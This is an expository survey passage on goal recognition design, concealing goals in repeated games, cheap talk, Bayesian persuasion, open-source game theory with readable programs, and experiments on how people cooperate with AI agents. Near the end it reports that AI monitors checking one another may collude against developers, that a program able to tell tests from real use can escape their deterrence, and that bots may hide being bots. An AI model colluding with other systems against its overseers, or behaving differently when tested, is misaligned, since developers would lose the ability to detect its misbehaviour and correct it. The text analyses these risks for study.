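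An agent that wants to hide its goal may adapt to the new layout. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, treat the design as a game against such an agent. Other methods let the observer intervene after the agent has started moving, as in *Active Goal Recognition Design* by Gall, Ruml and Keren. A designer can also leave every route open and change the rewards. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025), a leader chooses incentives so that agents of different types will behave differently and be easier to tell apart.

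### Learning to predict a design's effect

Most of these methods recalculate the agent's behaviour for each design they consider and assume people act nearly efficiently. In *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate worst-case distinctiveness directly from a layout and a model of how agents behave. The program uses the network to find the change that should lower this value most, makes that change, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement.

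The preprint *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) describes the experiments. On six-by-six grids, the new method took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for an exhaustive search, and reduced the value by a similar amount. On 13-by-13 grids, the exhaustive search took more than an hour for a single layout. There, the new method reduced the value more than programs that always made the single change that looked best, and it was at least three times as fast as them when many changes were allowed. These times exclude the preparation, in which the researchers calculated the true value for 150,000 random layouts.

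To model real behaviour, Kasumba and colleagues had 200 online workers play navigation games. A model that assumed workers took the shortest path predicted 71 per cent of their moves in the test data, and a network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84 per cent. Some of that gap may come from ties, because when several routes are tied for shortest, the model may predict one while the worker takes another.

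The researchers then recruited 200 workers to navigate 30 layouts, each in its original form or in one of three redesigned forms. Workers with different goals shared the fewest moves in the layouts designed with the learned model of behaviour. A program that saw only the first part of each route also inferred the goal most accurately in those layouts. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although the workers moved through small grids on a screen and had no reason to hide their goals.

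### Paying once for a barrier or repeatedly for a detour

Changing the surroundings can also alter what people expect of a robot. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot waiter that cannot fit between two restaurant tables and has to go around them. Customers don't know this, so its route looks odd. Two barriers between the tables would make the same route look sensible. The barriers improve explicability, because customers are puzzled by the robot's route, not its goal.

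Whether the barriers are worthwhile depends on how often the robot makes the trip. Kulkarni and colleagues choose the design with the lowest total:

total = α × surprise over all trips + β × cost of changes + κ × robot's cost per trip × number of trips

The weights α, β and κ set how much each part matters. The surprise of one trip grows exponentially with the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the one people expect. Each repetition counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, because people get used to odd behaviour. The cost of the barriers counts only once.

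Given six possible barriers, their program built none for a single trip and two for ten trips. The surprise over ten trips counts as 6.5 times the surprise of one, which was enough to justify building the two barriers.

Repeating a task more often does not always make changing the surroundings more worthwhile. In one delivery problem, the available changes made the robot perform an extra action each time, and the program chose none of them for 50 repetitions. Between 10 and 50 repetitions, the robot's extra work grows fivefold, but the total weight on surprise rises only from 6.5 to 9.9. A barrier that doesn't alter the robot's route avoids this extra work.

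The table shows the average effect of the chosen designs over ten repetitions in three simulated tasks.

| Task | Change in surprise | Change in robot's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | −85% | +10% |
| Moving on a grid | −59% | 0 |
| Delivering packages | −39% | +15% |

On the grid, the simulated observers wrongly believed that the robot could move diagonally, and the changes corrected this belief without changing the robot's behavior. Kulkarni and colleagues note that in practice this might mean telling people about the robot's limits. The grid average is unreliable because a few problems had very high surprise scores. None of the tasks involved human observers, so the study does not show how quickly people get used to a robot's detours.

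### When the owner decides who is readable

The person who chooses a layout is often not the one whose goals it reveals. In the airport, security staff gain an early warning and passengers lose some privacy. Keeping the shortest routes at six steps protects passengers from a longer walk, unless they want to hide their destination by going up first. With the barrier in place, these passengers must take two extra steps to return to the middle column before turning.

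The learned method offers less protection against longer walks, because its budget limits the number of changes to the layout and not the length of people's routes. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of human behaviour could also help people use goal recognition for unethical surveillance.

People can also benefit when their own goals are easier to recognize. Keren and colleagues suggest rearranging the furniture in the home of someone with a disability so that a monitoring system notices sooner when the person approaches a hot oven. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) applies the idea to a workspace that a person shares with a robot. The method uses Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, with the robot now observing the person, to score each arrangement by how clearly the person's movements would distinguish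 the intended object from the others. The robot can then respond sooner, and the person doesn't have to exaggerate their movements.

Owners may have aims unrelated to recognising goals. Pozanco and colleagues point out that an airport operator might want passengers to pass certain shops on the way to their gates. On the grid, forbidding two moves keeps an agent heading for one corner closer to the other corner, at an average distance of 3.86 steps instead of 5. The agent's shortest route still takes six steps, so a rule that only forbids lengthening that route would allow the change.

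In the restaurant, the owner pays for the barriers, but customers may have to walk around them. The formula has no separate term for that inconvenience, so the inconvenience affects the decision only if the designer includes it in the cost of the barriers.

A layout designed for privacy also affects everyone who uses it. The wall under the top row hides a passenger's destination from both a stalker and security staff, and it sends everyone through the same gap. An owner who wants to hide some people's goals and detect other people's cannot do both with that wall alone.

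## How much of a private goal to reveal over repeated encounters

An agent that hides a goal through its own behaviour, rather than behind a wall, has to decide what to show at every encounter. It may meet the same observer many times, as when a delivery robot passes the same guard each morning or two countries negotiate over weapons for years.

Game theorists call this a repeated game with incomplete information, in which two players play the same game many times and at least one of them doesn't know exactly which game it is. *Aumann Awarded Nobel Prize* (Neyman, 2006) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who says that players conceal information so that others cannot use it against them, and reveal it to use it themselves or to let others use it to their benefit.

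If a partner gains whenever the agent gains, the agent has no reason to conceal its goal and should reveal it at once. A pure opponent, who gains whatever the agent loses, can always ignore what it learns, so giving it information without getting anything in return never helps the agent. The agent may still have to reveal some information, because pursuing a private goal can expose that goal.

### Why card players and pursued animals randomise

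Unpredictability can protect even a player who has no secret. If a hare always turned left when a dog closed in, a dog that knew this could cut the corner. If both sides are equally good for escape and the hare picks one at random, the dog gains nothing by expecting either.

A card player also has a secret, the strength of their hand. Suppose the pot holds 2 coins, and a player whose hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless may bet 2 more. If the player bets only with the unbeatable hand, the opponent folds to every bet, and the player wins an average of 1 coin per hand. If the player also bets with half of the worthless hands, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls then loses 2 coins two times in three and wins 4 coins one time in three, so calling and folding are equally good. The player now averages 1.5 coins per hand whether the opponent calls or folds.

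The bet still raises the opponent's estimate of the probability of a good hand from 1/2 to 2/3. Random bluffing limits how much the opponent learns while letting the player play good and bad hands differently.

### A secret worth keeping

Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much to reveal when the same opponents meet repeatedly. Their theory first appeared in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, including *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, which Aumann reprinted in 2025. An informed player can use its information for a quick gain or hide it to gain more later, as the Nobel Prize committee's 2005 background paper explains.

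In the basic model, a random draw selects one of several games, and only one player learns the result. The players then repeat that game. After each round, both see the moves, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs.

Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, give an example with two equally likely games. The informed player chooses top or bottom, while the opponent chooses left or right. The informed player wins 1 from the opponent only at top-left in game A and only at bottom-right in game B.

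The same payoffs apply to the five-by-five grid. An agent makes many journeys with one secret goal, which is the left corner in game A and the right corner in game B. A guard can cover only one corner at a time.

| Agent's move | Game A, left corner open | Game A, right corner open | Game B, left corner open | Game B, right corner open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (go to left corner) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
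| Bottom (go to right corner) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent uses its information, it heads for its true goal on the first journey. The guard has to guess which corner to cover, so the agent wins 1/2 on average. But the agent's move shows the guard which game they are playing, so from then on the guard covers the right corner and the agent wins nothing.

If the agent ignores its information, it tosses a coin before each journey to choose a corner. It picks its true goal half the time and finds that corner open half of those times, so it wins 1/4 on average. The guard learns nothing from the coin tosses, so the agent can keep this average in every round. Over ten rounds it earns 2.5, compared with 0.5 if it uses its information from the start.

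An agent that knows when the last round will be can do slightly better by tossing coins until then and going to its true goal at the end, which earns 2.75 over ten rounds. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes a version with continuous movement, Hexner's homing game, in which an evader tries to end near a private target while a pursuer infers the target and tries to keep the evader away from it. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) works through the game's solution, in which the informed player reveals its target after a critical time.

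If the signs are reversed, so that the agent loses 1 wherever it used to win 1, it loses 1/4 per round on average by ignoring its information. But if it always plays bottom in game A and top in game B, it never loses. The opponent soon works out which game it is but can't exploit that knowledge, because the agent's chosen row contains only zeros.

### The smallest concave function

The two examples differ in how the agent's winnings depend on the opponent's belief. Let p be the probability the opponent gives to game A, and let u(p) be the most the agent can guarantee per round while ignoring its information. In the first example, the players then face an average game with p at top-left and 1 − p at bottom-right. By playing top with probability 1 − p, the agent wins the same amount whatever the guard does:

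u(p) = p × (1 − p)

At p = 1/2, this gives the 1/4 from the coin tosses. With the signs reversed, u(p) becomes −p × (1 − p).

The agent can also change p before it starts ignoring its information. Suppose it goes left on the first journey with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. A guard who knows this policy gives game A a probability of 3/4 after seeing the agent go left, and 1/4 after seeing it go right. These two beliefs still average 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires. Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) shows that the agent can produce any set of beliefs whose average, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the starting belief.

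After such a split, the agent earns u at whichever belief results. On a graph of u, its average winnings lie on the straight line joining the two points. The best it can do is therefore given by the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, where concave means that the function never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Aumann and Maschler proved that, in the long run, the agent can guarantee this amount and the opponent can keep it from getting more.

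Gilpin and Sandholm's third example shows why an agent might reveal only part of what it knows. The opponent now has three choices.

| Informed player's move | Game A: left, middle, right | Game B: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

An opponent who knows the game plays middle in A or left in B, and the informed player gets 0. An opponent who knows nothing plays right, where the payoffs average 0. But the informed player can do better by choosing top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B, then playing the chosen row in every round. After seeing top, the opponent gives game A a probability of 3/4 and expects to lose 3 by playing left and 1 by playing either middle or right. After bottom, the two games swap roles, as do left and middle, so the informed player gets 1 per round either way. Right no longer averages 0 because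 the opponent now thinks one game is more likely, but the opponent isn't sure enough to play left or middle without risking a loss.

| Example | u when opponent is certain | u at 1/4 or 3/4 | u at 1/2 | Long-run payoff from 1/2 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Reveal nothing |
| Signs reversed | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 0 | Reveal everything |
| Three columns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Move belief to 1/4 or 3/4 |

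Partial revelation is best when u is low at the current belief and at certainty but higher somewhere in between. If u is concave, the agent gains nothing by revealing any of its goal. If u is convex, as in the reversed game, the agent should reveal its goal completely.

The agent cannot beat this limit for long because every extra gain from its information also moves the opponent's belief, which must eventually settle. In a game with two states and a starting belief of 1/2, Renault's bound means that the belief moves by at most 0.05 per round on average over 100 rounds. Once the belief has nearly stopped moving, the agent is in effect ignoring the information it has not yet revealed, and it earns no more than u at that belief.

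### When the conditions change

The guard in the example sees where the agent goes but not whether it wins. Gilpin and Sandholm point out that visible payoffs would let the uninformed player quickly work out the game. A single win would then expose the agent's goal, and a guard who used that information would never let the agent win again. Real opponents can often see at least some of their losses, which makes long concealment harder than the example suggests.

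An agent that expects only a few encounters, or cares little about later ones, should use more of its information early. An agent's average payoff over n rounds can exceed the long-run limit, but by no more than a constant divided by the square root of n, according to Sylvain Sorin's review, in *Reviews and Comments*, of Aumann and Maschler's 1995 book.

The belief calculation assumes that the opponent knows the agent's policy and applies Bayes' rule. Against a guard who never learned and kept choosing at random, the agent should go to its true goal every time and win 1/2 per round. Relying on this is risky because even a guard who doesn't know the policy has a strategy that holds the agent to the theorem's limit. The section "Hiding a goal with ambiguous paths and decoys" describes algorithms for observers that learn.

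How much to reveal also depends on what the opponent can see. If the opponent receives only partial signals of the agent's moves, the agent can act on its secret in ways the opponent does not notice, so hiding information no longer requires ignoring it. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaced the lasting opponent with a series of short-lived ones. The theorem still held when these opponents saw all past actions perfectly. When they did not, the informed player could sometimes earn more than it would against one lasting opponent.

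The goal may also change between encounters. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) explains that when the goal is fixed, the agent has an optimal strategy that reveals information only in the first round. When the game can switch between two states, the opponent's belief drifts even if the agent reveals nothing. If the belief drifts into a range where concealment works poorly for the agent, the agent has to reveal information again to move it out.

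If both players have secrets, an infinitely long game may have no value, meaning there is no single amount that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) found that this problem can also arise when one player knows the game but is unsure what the opponent believes about it. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) allowed a wider class of long-run payoffs than the average over time. They found that the informed player can still guarantee the amount on the concave curve, but in some of these games the opponent cannot hold the player to that amount.

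In most real encounters, the two sides' interests are only partly opposed. Sorin's review describes cases from the last chapter of Aumann and Maschler's book in which both sides would gain from cooperating but cannot sustain it, because one lacks information and has reason to fear cheating. Agreements in such games can involve several rounds of signals and jointly run lotteries. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that two patient players can come close to any payoff a stable agreement could produce with a limited number of revelations.

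### People with a secret to keep

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested the theory in a Strasbourg laboratory. In the main test, 33 pairs played a version of the original game with a prize of 10 points instead of 1. Each pair played 20 games of one to five rounds and learned the payoffs only after each game. In a comparison group, neither player knew which game had been drawn, which made the game equivalent to matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ.

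| Rounds in game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, one player informed | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Observed, one player informed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Observed, neither informed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |

Informed players earned more on average than uninformed players in the same role, but they failed to ignore their private information when they should have. Their opponents made the choice that suited the true game more often than the theory predicts, which shows that the informed players revealed some of what they knew. Over five rounds, the informed players' average was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.5 points they would have earned by tossing a coin.

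In a different game, where full revelation was best, the opponents learned less than they should have, but still more than in the game that called for concealment. The players had therefore adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. Five rounds are too few to show whether people would learn to keep a secret over hundreds of encounters.

### Words between partners who partly disagree

An agent and an observer often share some interests and differ on others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a well-informed sender can tell a receiver in this situation through cheap talk, meaning free messages that the receiver cannot check. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range containing the truth.

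Suppose a robot knows the position of its goal on a shelf 100 centimetres long, and every position is equally likely. It tells a helper where the goal is, and the helper places a tray. The helper wants the tray at the goal, but the robot wants it 10 centimetres farther right. Each loses the square of the distance between the tray and the spot they prefer.

If the helper believed exact statements, the robot would add 10 centimetres to every one. The helper would learn to subtract 10, and the robot would then add more. The robot can still be believed if it says only whether the goal is to the left or right of the 30-centimetre mark. The helper then places the tray in the middle of that range, at 15 or 65. If the goal is at 30, the robot wants the tray at 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers 15 for any goal farther left and 65 for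 any goal farther right, so it tells the truth.

The same calculation for other gaps between their wishes gives the most precise messages the helper can believe.

| Gap between preferred positions | Ranges the robot can report |
|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 5 cm | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 cm | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 cm or more | 0–100 (nothing) |

The ranges widen towards the right because the robot wants to exaggerate in that direction. Its messages grow vaguer as interests diverge, and at a difference of 25 centimetres they convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating. They might not settle on it, since a helper who ignores every message gives the robot no reason to send meaningful ones. Kono and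 Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof of Crawford and Sobel's main theorem, but the theorem was right.

### Signals that would cost a liar more

Statements are unconvincing in these cases because a false one is as easy to make as a true one. An action can be more convincing if it would set back an agent with a different goal.

Suppose a gatekeeper on the five-by-five grid gives agents bound for the left corner a benefit worth three moves. Every agent would then say it was going left. A first step to the left adds no moves for an agent that is going there, but two for an agent that wants the right corner. The second agent would still take that step, because the benefit is worth more than two moves. Two steps to the left would add four moves, which is more than the benefit is worth, so the gatekeeper can believe an agent that goes left twice.

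The honest agent in this example loses nothing by signaling, so a signal can be credible without being wasteful. An impostor must lose more by sending the signal than it would gain from being believed, while an honest sender must lose less than it gains. A long warranty can work in the same way, because it is cheap for a maker of reliable machines and expensive for a maker of unreliable ones. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) calls one mathematical form of this requirement the Spence–Mirrlees condition. If being believed were worth five moves instead of three, an impostor would also gain by taking two steps to the left, so those steps would no longer be a credible signal.

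Evidence can be stronger still if only one kind of sender can produce it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Many real messages fall between these extremes. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) combines free messages with ones that are costly to falsify, and shows that the model approaches pure cheap talk as that cost shrinks.

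### Committing to a rule for disclosure

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that fixing a disclosure rule before learning the facts can help a sender influence a fully rational receiver who knows exactly what the sender is doing. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, but only 30 per cent are guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

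The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants out of 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A report of "guilty" is then right exactly half the time, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 defendants. The judge has no better response, even knowing how the investigation works.

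The prosecutor's problem has the same geometry as Aumann and Maschler's. The chance of conviction is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The smallest concave function above this step first rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the two theories match because, in an endless game with averaged payoffs, what the informed player earns in the opening rounds doesn't affect the average, so the moves in those rounds serve only as signals.

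The law in this example requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. Without that commitment, the prosecutor would say "guilty" every time, the judge would ignore it, and nobody would be convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that, with commitment, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information passes between them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, which has no such commitment, closer preferences make the most informative messages more precise.

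A robot that promises to signal its goal by a fixed rule has the same incentive as the prosecutor to break the rule once it knows the goal. Readable code is one way to make such a promise credible (see "Agents whose decision rules can be read").

Even a credible rule can fail if the sender misjudges the receiver. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly balanced between convicting and acquitting, so a judge who instead needed a 60 per cent probability of guilt would acquit all 100 defendants. A prosecutor who knew this could still have secured 50 convictions by letting the investigation accuse only 20 innocent people. Robertson similarly finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how much more heavily the judge weighs losses than gains.

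## Agents whose decision rules can be read

An observer can know an agent's goal without knowing how the agent will respond to what the observer does. The agent can reveal this too, by publishing the program that chooses its actions, so that others can check how it would treat them.

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so self-interested players both defect and get 0.

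An unconditional promise to cooperate hurts the player who makes it, because the other player then earns 3 by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. A promise can lead to mutual cooperation only if it depends on what the other player will do.

### A program that recognises its copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) shows how to write such a promise. Each player submits a program to a computer that runs both, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based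 cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to 1984.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that readable programs can sustain any outcome in which every player gets at least as much as they could secure against opponents determined to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 0, so very unequal deals are possible. For example, the programs might have one player always cooperate and the other defect 60 per cent of the time. The first would average 0.2 and the second 2.6, but the first could not gain by submitting a different program, because the punishment would leave it with 0. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readability makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

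Exact matching is fragile as well. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds even a comment to the program, the two versions defect against each other. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text.

### Checking behaviour instead of text

A sturdier program checks what the other program does. It could simulate the other program, but if each began by simulating the other, neither would finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. Suppose it cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average. The chain always ends in cooperation,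 which every earlier program in it then copies. An opponent that always defects earns only 0.15 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating.

Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method has a problem with more than two players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so each run starts 1.9 new runs on average and the total keeps growing.

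Another approach, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), uses mathematical proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell study programs that can search only for proofs up to a set length. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

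Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, provided the length limit is high enough. This is hard to predict, since each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if proved, the system can also prove the statement itself. If there were a short proof that both DUPOCs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

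### How readability can backfire

The same logic leads two copies of a more trusting program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), to defect against each other. A short proof that both defect would make both defect, so this proof exists too, and both get nothing.

Critch and colleagues guessed that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for their own proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, and CUPOD gets a payoff of −1.

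Duclaux and colleagues also showed that a program meant only to pre-empt exploitation defects against an opponent that always cooperates, refuting an example in the earlier paper, where Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate. The program defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". A proof would make the program defect, and the statement would then be true because its "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, so the program defects.

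Critch and colleagues apply these results to institutions that reveal their rules to each other. Two companies may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. Revealing their rules could then cause the defection that both fear. They suggest that institutions adopt DUPOC-like policies before they reveal their inner workings. A drawback is that DUPOC also defects against a willing partner whose code is too complex for it to analyse.

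Cooperation between readable agents can also harm other people. When a shop promises to match any lower price, its rivals know that a price cut would win them few customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that such promises can lead every seller to charge the price a monopolist would. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar worry about AI systems that developers use to check one another. Each system may gain by reporting the other's misbehaviour, but both do better if neither reports, so cooperating with each other means colluding against the developers.

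### Dispositions that show in part

People cannot read each other's rules as programs can, but they are not completely opaque either. The philosopher David Gauthier called them translucent, and argued in the 1980s that this can make it rational to be a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with people they take to be conditional cooperators and defects against everyone else. Whether it does depends on how well people recognise one another. With the payoffs used here, when conditional cooperators make up half the population, they do better than defectors only if they recognise each other more than twice as often as a defector fools them. When they make up a tenth, the ratio has to be more than six to one.

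The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions help people tell trustworthy people from defectors, because signs such as blushing are hard to fake. He also expected some defectors to survive, since people stop checking carefully once nearly everyone is trustworthy.

Capraro and Halpern apply translucency to a single decision. Suppose a player expects a partner to cooperate, but suspects that the partner might notice a decision to defect in time to defect too. Cooperating earns 2, while defecting earns 3 if it goes unnoticed and 0 if it doesn't, so cooperating is better on average if the chance of being noticed is above one third. Critch and colleagues caution that this line of work assumes players know one another to be rational even in situations that never arise, an assumption that may be unrealistic for present-day institutions.

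Duclaux and colleagues measured how much visibility a set of programs needs to cooperate. They gave each of eight short programs a signal about which of the eight it was facing, and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removed. A caution setting determined how sure a program had to be that it was facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure, a signal that removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty left mutual defection as the only stable outcome. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became stable, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reached it. When programs had to be only 50 per cent sure, a signal based on behaviour had to remove 14 per cent of the uncertainty, and one based on similarity of code had to remove 7 per cent.

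The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears when visibility is high, but it does not begin at a single threshold.

The effect of transparency also depends on what the signal reveals. Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. They prove that the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Their example is an observer who knows only how a program behaved on a set of tests. The owner can change the program's behaviour everywhere else, so the tests deter bad behaviour only if the program cannot distinguish them from real use.

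### Releasing a secret on condition

A readable rule can also protect private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that an agent reveal what it knows only if the other side has committed not to exploit that information.

Suppose a doorkeeper on the five-by-five grid earns a small tip for unlocking the agent's corner early, which saves the agent a one-move wait. The doorkeeper could earn more by selling the agent's goal to a rival. If nothing prevents the sale, the agent does best to go up first and say nothing. It then needs seven moves, including the wait, and the doorkeeper earns nothing. Now suppose both are programs whose code can be read. The agent's program reveals its goal only after checking that the doorkeeper's program will unlock the door and tell nobody, whichever corner the agent names. The agent then arrives in six moves, and the doorkeeper gets the tip.

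*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Being able to prove a secret can also be a disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a listener who learned everything would leave the speaker no better off than if they had walked away. It finds that, in some equilibria, a speaker who can show hard evidence may end up worse off than one who has none. One reason is that silence looks suspicious when the listener knows the speaker could have proved something.

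### People who exploit cooperative machines

In theory, a cooperative agent is safe only if it cooperates conditionally. Experiments with people suggest that conditional cooperation matters more for machines than for humans. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play one-off games for money with either another person or an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

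| Game | Participants | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 403 in both roles | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |

Distrust does not explain the gap. In the trust game, 83 per cent of second players had expected the AI to cooperate and 79 per cent had expected a human to, and they knew their partner had cooperated before they made their own choice. A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. In the stag hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating, and the difference between humans and AI in that game was not significant.

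Taking points from a program may hurt nobody, and Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. Their participants also could not read the AI's decision rule. They knew only that its developers were designing it to weigh outcomes much as people do.

The effect varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, second players cooperated with humans 66 per cent of the time and with AI 56 per cent, but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41 and 42 per cent. A sample of this size could have missed a small effect, but the gap in the trust game was significantly smaller than in the United States. People who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at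 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

### Bots that pass as people

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested how disclosing that a partner is a machine affects cooperation. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and misinformed about half of each group about which it was. The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

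People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage. The drop was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and persisted even though the bots went on rewarding cooperation. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made practically no difference.

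Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) similarly found that fairness, trust and cooperation fell when people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether it was.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether society might let bots hide that they are bots in return for better cooperation. A bot cannot ask each partner for permission without revealing itself, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), prefers that people have a right to know when they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

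Players who were told they were facing a bot were not told that it would reward cooperation and punish defection. The experiment therefore shows that labeling a bot can reduce cooperation, but it does not show whether people would cooperate more with a bot whose decision rule they could read.

### Cars that always stop

Self-driving cars may face a similar problem. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop for them, they can step into the road whenever they like, and the car may make little progress on a busy street. The game of chicken shows the incentive. In the version Karpus and colleagues used in 2021, two players who both give way get 70 points each. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100, and if neither does, both get nothing. Pushing ahead earns more on average if the other side gives way more than 40 per cent of the time. Against a car that always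 stops, pushing ahead earns 100 points instead of 70.

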